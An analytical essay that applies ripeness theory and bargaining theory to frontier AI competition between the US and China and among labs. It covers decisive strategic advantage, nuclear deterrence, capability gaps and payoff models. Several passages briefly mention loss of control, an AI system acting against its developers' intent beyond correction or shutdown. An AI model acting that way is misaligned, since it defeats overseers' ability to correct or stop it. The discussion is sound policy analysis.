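# Whether frontier AI competition is a stalemate: ripeness theory and the expectation of decisive advantage

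## What ripeness theory requires before rivals negotiate

Ripeness theory, which comes from the study of conflict resolution, explains when the parties to a conflict become willing to negotiate an end to it. The political scientist I. William Zartman gave the theory its standard statement in *Ripeness* (2000), after nearly two decades of work on civil and regional wars. He argues that parties settle when their own ways of getting what they want have failed and continuing the conflict has become painful. They then often take up proposals that had been available for years. Much of the older writing on negotiation focused on terms rather than timing, and assumed that parties would sign if offered a fair midpoint or a formula that left both sides better off.

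The United States and China, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are still competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. There are many proposals for these rivals to slow down together or accept common limits. If Zartman is right, the quality of these proposals matters little while each rival thinks it can win, and many people in and around the race expect the winner to take nearly everything. Whether the rivals could ever come to see their contest as a stalemate is therefore disputed.

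### The hurting stalemate and the way out

Zartman defines a conflict as ripe when both parties perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out of it. In a mutually hurting stalemate, each side believes that it cannot escalate to victory and that the deadlock is painful. The pain need not be equal or have the same cause on both sides. To perceive a way out, each side must sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one, but neither needs a particular settlement in mind. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps because it sets a deadline, though the definition does not require one.

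The reasoning is that people weigh harms against benefits, and look for another path when the one they are on becomes painful. Zartman also describes this in game theory terms, as a change in how the parties see their situation, from a prisoner's dilemma (each does better by fighting on, whatever the other does) to chicken (mutual fighting is the worst outcome for both).

He states the theory in numbered propositions, of which four matter here:

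1. Ripeness is necessary for negotiations to begin, but not sufficient.
2. A conflict is ripe if the parties perceive themselves to be in a hurting stalemate and perceive the possibility of a negotiated way out.
3. A hurting stalemate has objective and subjective elements, and only the subjective ones are necessary and sufficient for it to exist.
4. Ripeness exists if an observer can find the parties' own expressions of pain, impasse and inability to bear further escalation, tied to objective evidence such as casualties and costs, together with expressions of a sense of a way out.

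Under Proposition 1, a ripe moment leads to negotiations only if someone seizes it. Parties who let it pass may lose faith in a deal or recover their hope of winning. The theory also does not predict when a ripe moment will come.

Proposition 3 has the largest consequences for AI. Whether there is a hurting stalemate depends on whether the parties perceive one, however clear or flimsy the evidence looks to others. Proof that nobody can win the AI race would therefore have no bearing on ripeness until the people running the race believed it.

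*Timing Mediation Initiatives* (2010), a handbook for mediators by Zartman and de Soto, turns proposition 4 into a list of signs that outsiders can use to judge what the parties believe. The first is failed escalation. An attempt to break out of a deadlock shows only that a party still hopes to win, and the hurting stalemate arises when the attempt fails. Other signs include costs higher than leaders had promised, casualties in groups whose support the leaders need, a change of leader, and allies who have begun to tire. The handbook also suggests watching for signs that a party sees a way out, such as a dropped precondition or a unilateral ceasefire, but it warns that a ceasefire may only give an army time to rearm.

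Parties' statements are harder to interpret than events. Zartman and de Soto note that parties avoid open statements that might sound like capitulation, so evidence that they perceive a stalemate tends to come from leaks, trial balloons and small changes in stock phrases, often contradicted the same week. Confident public statements are weaker evidence of confidence than they seem, because a leader who has privately given up on winning has good reason to keep saying the opposite.

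Several critics argue that the theory is circular because it infers ripeness from the fact that talks succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can identify signs of ripeness without knowing what happened next. This answers the logical objection, but much of his testimony comes from the memoirs of diplomats who did know what happened next. The best evidence for any case is therefore records made before the talks turned serious.

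### What a hurting stalemate is not

Some situations resemble a hurting stalemate from a distance and lack one of its parts:

- **A costly contest that someone may still win.** Eritrea's war of independence from Ethiopia was ruinous for both sides, Zartman counts it among the conflicts that no mediator could have settled in the early 1980s, and the Eritreans won it in 1991.
- **A tie that nobody minds.** Cyprus has stayed divided for decades, but the dividing line is quiet and tourists cross it, a condition that Sözen (2026), in *Cyprus After the Elections*, calls a "comfortable stalemate".
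- **A close race.** Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone papers at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent.
- **A defeat.** Germany stopped fighting in May 1945 because it had lost, and its enemies had no need to bargain.

A close race in AI is easy to mistake for a stalemate. Rival developers may release systems of similar ability within weeks of each other, yet either may still expect to pull ahead, and being level may make one more push seem worth the money.

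### El Salvador, November 1989

In El Salvador's civil war, a US-backed government fought the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance that five guerrilla groups formed in late 1980. The postwar United Nations Commission on the Truth records that the FMLN launched a "final offensive" in January 1981. It failed, but both sides could still escalate. The United States restored military aid within days and then greatly increased it. In 1982, the guerrillas destroyed six of the air force's fourteen UH-1H helicopters in an attack on one base. The two sides held talks in 1983 and 1984 without result.

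In October 1989 the Salvadoran government and the FMLN guerrillas met in San José, Costa Rica. The government thought the guerrillas were militarily finished and, according to Montgomery's *Getting to Peace in El Salvador*, demanded an immediate ceasefire and their unconditional surrender. The FMLN concluded that the government was not serious. The talks ended on 18 October with the two sides no closer to agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *El Salvador's Bid for Cease-Fire Fails* (1989), though they agreed to meet again in November. Before they could, a bomb hit the offices of a trade union federation, the FMLN suspended the talks, and on 11 November it attacked the capital and other cities in the largest offensive of the war. By 12 December the fighting had killed more than 2,000 people.

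The guerrillas penetrated the main cities but could not spark a popular uprising, and the army could neither keep them out nor crush them. Alvaro de Soto, the UN official who mediated the peace, wrote in a passage Zartman quotes that "neither side could defeat the other". The United Nations commission likewise concluded that the parties realised decisive victory was out of reach and resumed negotiating "in greater earnest". On 31 January 1990, fifteen weeks after the San José talks broke up, President Alfredo Cristiani formally asked the United Nations to mediate. The parties signed a human rights agreement that July, agreed on constitutional reforms in April 1991 and signed the final peace agreement in January 1992.

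In late November 1989, both armies were still publishing analyses that boasted of their gains, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Offensive Pushed Salvador War to New, Bloodier Level*. Either they had not yet recognized the stalemate or the boasts were for show. Envío, a Nicaraguan magazine, said the offensive was meant mainly to force the government to negotiate, rather than to take power. If that is right, the guerrillas had largely given up on outright victory beforehand (de Soto says they had been revising their strategy since 1988), and the offensive mostly changed minds on the government's side.

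After the offensive, American priorities also moved from supporting the counterinsurgency to supporting a settlement, a US diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor (*In El Salvador, Both Sides Say That New Year Pact Will End Long Civil War*). Zartman and de Soto add that large landowners had shifted into urban industry and commerce and no longer needed the war, and that as the Cold War ended, foreign patrons were losing interest in such conflicts.

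Still, the government demanded surrender in October but asked for a mediator in January, and the fighting in between is the obvious explanation for its change in assessment. The case is good evidence that a perceived stalemate can lead to serious talks, but much weaker evidence that talks require one, since one success cannot rule out other routes to negotiation.

### Serious talks and tactical ones

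The parties in El Salvador's war had met repeatedly before they perceived a stalemate. If every such meeting counted as negotiation, proposition 1 would be false. Zartman therefore limits the theory to "serious" or "sincere" negotiation, in which the parties are really searching for a joint outcome. He excludes talks held to rest and rearm or to placate outsiders. The October 1989 round, with its demand for surrender, looks like one of these excluded talks, at least on the government's side.

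The distinction is reasonable, but it could let a defender of the theory dismiss any talks that began without a stalemate as insincere. Zartman concedes that motives are hard to tell apart at the outset, and that negotiators may not know their own. The theory stays testable if seriousness is judged by conduct during the talks, such as whether a party drops a demand that the other could never accept, or gives up something it would miss if the talks collapsed. El Salvador's later rounds meet this standard. Montgomery describes both sides tacitly agreeing to work only from UN drafts, and the FMLN giving up its long-standing demand to join the armed forces in exchange for a part in a new civilian police. Whether the fighting stopped would be the wrong test, because the FMLN stepped up its operations in November 1990 to get stalled talks moving.

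The same caution applies to AI diplomacy. Ahead of an American–Chinese dialogue on AI planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to share their concerns about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intent and nobody can correct or stop it. It also warned against expecting a treaty. The two governments may hold useful and sincere talks about accidents without addressing the race itself, so the existence of such talks does not refute Zartman.

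### The argument that AI competition cannot ripen

Applied to frontier AI, the theory yields a short and pessimistic argument:

- **Premise 1.** Rivals negotiate seriously only if they perceive a mutually hurting stalemate.
- **Premise 2.** The rivals in frontier AI expect that someone can win decisively.
- **Premise 3.** Nothing short of the outcome will change that expectation.
- **Conclusion.** AI competition will not ripen in time.

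The wording of premise 2 omits a step. A stalemate requires each side to believe that it cannot win. A government that expected its rival to win might be eager to talk, but the rival would then have little reason to agree. The argument therefore still holds as long as at least one side expects to win.

A case in which rivals made real concessions while one of them still expected to win would refute Premise 1. Zartman allows that an attractive prospect may sometimes draw parties into talks without a painful deadlock, and cites the opening of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East, but he finds few examples. The Rhodesian settlement is a harder case for the premise. According to Zartman's summary of Stephen Stedman's study, every party may have seen victory in the settlement itself, so they had to give up on winning by war but not on winning altogether. The psychologist Dean Pruitt, in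 *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, recasts the theory in terms of variables rather than necessary states, and looks at each actor separately. If readiness comes in degrees, a strong motive of another kind might make up for a weak sense of stalemate. Nearly all the evidence also comes from armed conflicts, where the pain is easy to count.

Premise 2 requires evidence of what the rivals believe, and public statements are a poor guide to that. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes President Trump's declaration that America "is going to win it". Winning could mean a larger share of the market, which a rival would survive, or a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Only the second meaning supports the premise. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explicitly makes this stronger claim, arguing that the first-mover advantage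 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, turns a stalemate into "a sprint". But this is one analyst's view, and it doesn't show that the rivals share it.

Whether the view is correct is a separate question. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that AI could give a superpower such an advantage as needing its own analysis. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities more widely. Such technical evidence affects ripeness only if it reaches decision-makers. Their budgets, their private assessments and what they refuse to trade away show more about what they expect than their speeches do.

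Premise 3 is the most open to counterexamples because of the word "nothing". El Salvador's government changed its expectations before anyone had won. Zartman also reports Stedman's point that a new leader may perceive a stalemate where the old one saw none. Zartman and de Soto give the example of Charles de Gaulle, who came to power in 1958 and brought France into negotiations over Algeria.

Yet El Salvador also suggests why somemight believe premise 3. Almost nine years separated the two great offensives, and both sides survived each one and could learn from it. Rivals racing for a decisive advantage may not get the same chance. If one side's attempt to pull ahead succeeds, the contest is over, and if it fails, that side can blame a shortage of computing power and try again. Zartman thinks ripeness is hard to achieve far ahead of a crisis, though he points to South Africa, where fear of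 a coming catastrophe was enough to open talks. Settling premise 3 would therefore require evidence on whether something other than a failed offensive like the one in San Salvador could lead AI rivals to negotiate before one of them has won.

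## What winning the AI race would mean

AI competition can ripen only if each side stops believing that it can win, so a great deal depends on what "winning" means. People who talk about winning the AI race have at least four outcomes in mind:

1. Military dominance. One state's weapons and defenses give it a decisive advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals.
2. A self-reinforcing research lead. The leader's AI systems speed up its own AI research so much that nobody can catch up.
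3. Capture of most of the profits. One company, or one country's companies, earns nearly all the money in AI.
4. A lasting but limited lead. One country stays richer or better armed because of AI, while its rivals can still compete and defend themselves.

A limited lead would not settle the contest. The United States had the larger economy throughout the Cold War and still had to bargain with the Soviet Union over arms. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, distinguishes a race that a country can lead from one that it can win, and finds both views in recent American policy. He reasons that if the race has no endpoint, a country does best to keep whatever advantage it can while working on the dangers both countries face. A government with that outlook could accept limits on AI without giving up a victory it expected. Any of the other three outcomes could be decisive,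 although capturing the profits would decide the contest only among companies.

### Decisive strategic advantage since 2014

The idea of a decisive advantage comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his account, whether anyone gets one depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If it lasts days and the follower is months behind, the leader finishes before the follower has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

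According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Bostrom raised the idea while discussing open and closed AI development, not great-power competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated AI researchers to compress about a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army with few losses. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might give just as lopsided an advantage, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of small drones could sabotage launchers.

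Later defenders have focused on the nuclear part. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) depicts an American and a Chinese project racing to superintelligence. The Cairo Review agrees with a critic's view that such scenarios assume leaders will be "extremely cavalier" about the strategic balance. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another, which no state has been able to attempt for decades without inviting devastating retaliation.

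### A research lead that feeds on itself

Nearly all of these arguments start with a developer building AI systems that can do a useful share of AI research. Those systems help it build better ones, which do more of the research, and its progress accelerates. A rival that was a few months behind then falls further behind.

A self-reinforcing lead is permanent only if the leader uses its time ahead to do something irreversible, or if the acceleration depends on something the follower lacks, such as enough computing power. Suppose that the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, but L months later. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the follower's is C(t − L), and the gap between them is C(t) − C(t − L), or roughly L multiplied by the current pace of progress. When progress accelerates, the gap in capability grows, but the gap in time stays at L months because the follower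 also accelerates when it reaches the same stage.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lag amounts to about 8 points. If AI assistance tripled the pace, the same lag would amount to about 24 points, so a lead that is merely useful today could become very large even if it stayed seven months long.

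Anthropic notes in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that developers increasingly use AI to help train new models, and it cites the resulting acceleration as a reason for urgent policy action. How much this speeds up overall progress is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024, but links this to reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The best score has since risen at a fast but constant rate, whereas a feedback loop strong enough to decide the race ought to make it accelerate.

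However, this is weak evidence against such a loop. The index covers only models with enough public results, and companies may use a better model internally for months before releasing it. Improvements could also be getting harder to find while help from AI makes up the difference, in which case the line would stay straight until that help became much stronger. The figures are some evidence that a sudden jump hasn't happened yet, but they are little help in predicting whether one will.

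### Getting past nuclear retaliation

A research lead would not by itself let one government dictate terms to another. The argument for military dominance adds several steps:

1. The government turns its best AI systems to weapons research and gains years or decades of progress on its rivals.
2. It builds and deploys the new weapons before the rivals can copy them or find countermeasures.
3. It can now disable almost every enemy missile silo, mobile launcher and nuclear-armed submarine at once, and stop most of whatever survives.
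4. Its rivals know this and give in.

The third step is decisive strategic advantage, which Pimpale defines in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* as the ability to incapacitate *all* other states' nuclear arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The United States would not meet this definition if it could disarm China but not Russia.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* explains why the speed of the jump matters. If the United States had had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines at sea, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Weapons improved slowly enough for each side to protect its second-strike forces, which would survive an attack and retaliate. Superintelligence might not leave enough time to do this.

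Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani give the opposing case in an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. Nuclear-armed states have always been hard to coerce because they can retaliate. Even a first strike that was 95% effective would be an enormous gamble, since it would leave 30 warheads from an arsenal of 600. While the attacker was still preparing, the target could hide its launchers better, add decoys and warheads, or get ready to fire on warning of an attack. The attacker could never rehearse against the real forces, so its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an untested system.

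The two camps disagree more about timing than about weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could open windows of vulnerability before rivals adapted. Pimpale's argument depends on a country designing and deploying physical hardware, which takes factories and testing as well as ideas. Breaking a rival's capacity for nuclear retaliation therefore looks like the hardest of the conditions for military dominance. A worried rival can also work to prevent it, for instance by putting more missiles on submarines.

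Winter-Levy says that nuclear deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". A country well ahead in AI might therefore win valuable concessions on trade or territory without being able to impose its will in general.

### Capturing the profits

In the commercial version of winning, the company with the best model attracts most of the buyers, spends their money on more chips and researchers, and uses those to build the best model again. The cycle ends in a winner-take-all market only if buyers value the best model far more than the second best and competitors can't sell something nearly as good for much less.

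Cheap competitors already put the second condition in doubt. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (where a model carries out a series of steps itself) that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst expects a price war among more than 1,100 language models in China, which may leave no firm with an edge and the industry without profits until 2030 (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026).

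But Chinese AI companies earn much less than American companies with similar abilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This supports the idea that revenue concentrates near the frontier, but it does not show that one company will take it all, since OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the same customers. Even a commercial monopoly would not give the company's home government control over a foreign state, which could block the product or subsidize a worse one.

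### How long leads last

Individual models usually lead only briefly. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year, but the top model has since changed 17 times and the median stay has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months. Companies hold the lead somewhat longer than models do, because a company sometimes replaces its own model at the top.

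No model keeps the lead on the index for long, but the United States has held it since 2023. Epoch AI found that American developers have built every model at the frontier in that period, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, give another measure of how fast others catch up. Epoch AI found that they lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up even if it wins only 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the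 lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which takes nearly seven months to cover at 14 points a year. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more, partly because they measure different things. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and matches Chinese models with earlier American ones, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on the LiveBench benchmark. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's average and adds time for models American companies have built but not released. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, looks ahead to the effects of tighter export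 controls and a crackdown on copying.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier US models, by release date | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| The Business Times, October 2026 | Best LiveBench scores | 3%, down from 15% earlier in 2026 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possible future lag | Up to 9 months |
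| ChinaTalk, late 2026 | Released models | 6–7 months, plus about 2 for unreleased ones |

The 3% figure may describe much the same situation as the others, even though it alone suggests parity, because scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with the best American models on mathematics contests, where all of them scored around 95% or more. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. *How far behind are open models?* also concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The gap is better measured in months, and six to nine months is a fair reading of the evidence.

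### Whether followers can keep following

A decisive win also requires that no rival catches up quickly, and most of these figures suggest that rivals do. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from someone else's. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American labs have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones. The institute estimated that this alone should give American labs a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts the lead by about half. ChinaTalk thinks the reduction is slightly larger when other forms of copying are included, such as the use of cheap second-hand training data and stolen research ideas.

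If that is right, imitation is fast partly because leaders have allowed it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. It also argues that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast, because it sells models that compete with the Chinese ones. Still, the "fast follower" objection assumes that imitation will stay fast, and the leader can try to slow it.

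Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, raises an objection that would hold even if copying stopped entirely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favored the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, regardless of who invented it. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it had many engineers who could put new machinery to use across many industries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them, and they expect adoption to take decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because they had to be redesigned around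 it.

If power comes through diffusion, being first to a new model matters little, and the winner gains only a limited lead that builds gradually. The United States might still gain that lead. A Foreign Affairs article from November 2026, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ* ("The hidden US advantage in AI"), disputes the common view that China is better at adoption. It reports that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and that small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek lacked the information systems to supply it with data.

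The diffusion argument is a strong objection to claims that the first country to build AGI would quickly transform its whole economy. It is a weaker objection to the military argument, which requires only one laboratory and one weapons program to change quickly. Armies and arms factories also adopt technology slowly, but a government in a hurry can speed up a few of them much more than it can speed up every hospital and small business. The diffusion argument also assumes that people do the adopting, while Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on AI systems taking over much of that work.

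### Why a small gap does not prove a stalemate

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Ripeness depends on what the two sides believe, and a gap this small can encourage each of them to think that it can still win, though it could also be read as a sign that neither can.

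The follower can find encouragement in the same evidence. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, close behind two American models, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September. Optimists in both Beijing and Washington could find support in that record, depending on which month they chose. Kimi K3 was far behind in cyber tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

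Each side also has a plausible plan for improving its position. American officials can hope that cutting off chips and distillation would double their lead, and ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs. Chinese officials can hope that domestic chips will remove their main handicap. Both plans are more attractive to someone who expects AI to speed up AI research. If the pace tripled, for example, a month's lead would be worth more than it is now, so a gap that would otherwise hardly matter could be worth fighting hard over.

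A failed escalation, the first sign on Zartman and de Soto's list, would be evidence of a stalemate. The United States might, for example, tighten its controls, shut out the distillers and find a year later that the gap with China had not changed. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst already doubts that the controls are working, while Ahmed reports that they may be about to push China further behind. As long as informed people can disagree about this, a government that wants to believe another escalation will work will find someone who agrees.

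## When a winner-take-all prize leaves room for a deal

Bargaining theory, which studies when rivals settle and when they fight, gives reason to doubt premise 1, that rivals who each think one more push will win the race will not negotiate seriously. Two rivals who each have a real chance of winning everything may still both do better by settling, because the contest consumes resources and either could lose.

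### Why rivals who could win might settle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard version of the argument. Fearon starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and resources in a war. Whatever the result, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach such an agreement, as well as why each hoped to gain from fighting.

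Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. If they can't agree on a split, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A wins with probability p and fighting costs the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB.

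There is no stalemate in this example, because both players know that if they fight, one of them will win outright. They prefer to settle because fighting is a gamble. Fearon assumes only that they don't enjoy gambling with everything they have, which he thinks is true of nearly all leaders.

The range of settlements both sides would accept is as wide as their combined costs of competing. War destroys things, but AI companies offset their costs by selling what they build along the way. If sales cover the full cost of the race, there may be no such range, unless the rivals dislike risk or the race endangers them both.

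### What gets in the way

Mutual optimism can eliminate the range. If each player is certain of winning the $100, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give both of them that much. Fearon argues that fully rational rivals would disagree about the odds only if they had different information, and that they could resolve the disagreement by sharing it. But they have reasons to bluff and to keep real advantages secret.

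His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. AI developers have a similar problem with unreleased models and research methods, since proving a lead may mean showing a rival how to close it.

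A deal may also be hard to reach if the prize cannot be divided. Decisive advantage looks like an extreme case, because two rivals cannot both have the power to impose their will on each other. Fearon thinks that such prizes are rare in practice, because rivals can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. The winner of an AI race could likewise share its profits or technology. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep sharing even after the winner had become too strong for anyone to force it to.

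A deal can also fail because nobody can enforce its promises. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later. If pf is one side's chance of winning when it strikes first and ps its chance when it strikes second, no peace agreement can hold without an enforcer once pf − ps exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

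Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large, and says that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks a slower version of the problem is more common, in which a rising power cannot promise not to exploit its future strength. Even if both sides agree about who is stronger, its rival may fight now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and also treats unenforceable promises as a more serious obstacle than an indivisible prize. This seems right, since most ways of dividing the prize depend on such a promise.

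### A worked example

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how these obstacles interact. Winning is worth 100 and defeat −100. A verified mutual halt is worth 40 to each side, and racing lowers a side's payoff by 5. If both sides race, the leader wins with probability 0.7. A side that races alone wins for certain.

| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 40 | 40 |
| Both race | 35 | −45 |
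| Only the leader races | 95 | −100 |
| Only the laggard races | −100 | 95 |

Mutual racing is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 35 to the leader. Even with a 70% chance of total victory, the leader slightly prefers a mutual halt, and the laggard strongly prefers one. But racing alone is worth 95, and halting alone is worth −100. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Since both sides want the mutual halt, the obstacle to a deal is the lack of enforcement.

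*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing in the same form before criticizing it, and warns against reading much into the payoffs beyond their order. The order is enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma. The thresholds below depend on the numbers, so only the direction in which the thresholds move matters.

Suppose a side puts its chance of winning a two-sided race at p. Racing is worth 200p − 105, which exceeds the 40 points it gets from the halt only if p is above 72.5%. For both sides to prefer the race, their estimates would have to total more than 145%, so at least one would have to be badly wrong. If they agree on the odds, at most one will refuse an even deal, and an uneven deal might satisfy it. A leader with a 90% chance values the race at 75, while the laggard values it at −85. If the laggard gave the leader a little more than 35 of its 40 points from the halt,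 perhaps as trade concessions, both would do better than by racing.

The same threshold determines how well verification has to work. If one side cheats, it gains a head start, and both sides race once the other notices. A leader that began with a 70% chance of winning gains from cheating if the head start adds more than 2.5 percentage points, while a laggard that began at 30% needs it to add more than 42.5 points. Inspectors who caught only large violations could therefore deter the laggard but miss a smaller violation that would tempt the leader.

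The result also depends on how bad defeat is. If defeat is worth 0 instead of −100, perhaps because the winner gains only a limited lead, mutual racing is worth 65 to the leader, so the leader refuses to halt. The chance of winning above which a side prefers to race falls to 45%, so even two evenly matched rivals who judge the odds correctly would both rather race. No side payment can make both prefer halting, because racing is now worth 90 to them together and halting only 80. They could still gain by letting one side develop the technology alone and sharing the proceeds, but only by the 5 points the other side would save by not racing.

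Fear of a decisive defeat can give a leader a reason to stop that it would not have in a contest with lower stakes. This complicates the pessimistic argument, which treats the expectation of a decisive result only as an obstacle to a deal. However, the higher stakes also make a deal more dangerous to keep, because a side that halts while its rival races loses 100 rather than nothing.

### Adding a catastrophe

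Suppose that racing can also cause a catastrophe for both sides, such as a loss of control, and that a mutual halt avoids it. Let r be the risk of that catastrophe when one side races alone.

If the catastrophe is as bad as defeat, racing alone is worth 95 − 200r, which is less than the 40 points from a halt once r exceeds 27.5%. Above that threshold, a side prefers to halt if its rival halts but still races if it expects the rival to race, so the game is a trust dilemma. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad as defeat, racing alone is worth 95 − 1,100r, and the threshold falls to 5%.

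Mutual racing is the only stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma mutual restraint is also stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws this distinction and argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Fearon thinks a few states could easily solve a pure trust dilemma by talking, but this may be harder with AI because the rivals would also need similar views of the danger. With the worse catastrophe, racing alone is worth 29 to a government that puts the risk at 6%, and 51 to one that puts it at 4%. The first government would therefore keep to a mutual halt while the second would cheat, even though their expert advisers might barely disagree about the risk.

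### From prisoner's dilemma to chicken

Zartman associates a hurting stalemate with a shift to a game of chicken. That shift occurs here only if racing against a rival that is also racing becomes worse than yielding to it.

A bigger catastrophe does not on its own make a side prefer yielding to racing, because a side that halts while its rival races is still exposed to whatever the rival causes. If the risk is the same with one racer as with two, the size of the catastrophe cancels out when a side compares the two options. If r is the probability of catastrophe, the leader gains 140(1 − r) − 5 by joining the race, and the laggard gains 60(1 − r) − 5. Both figures are positive unless catastrophe is almost certain.

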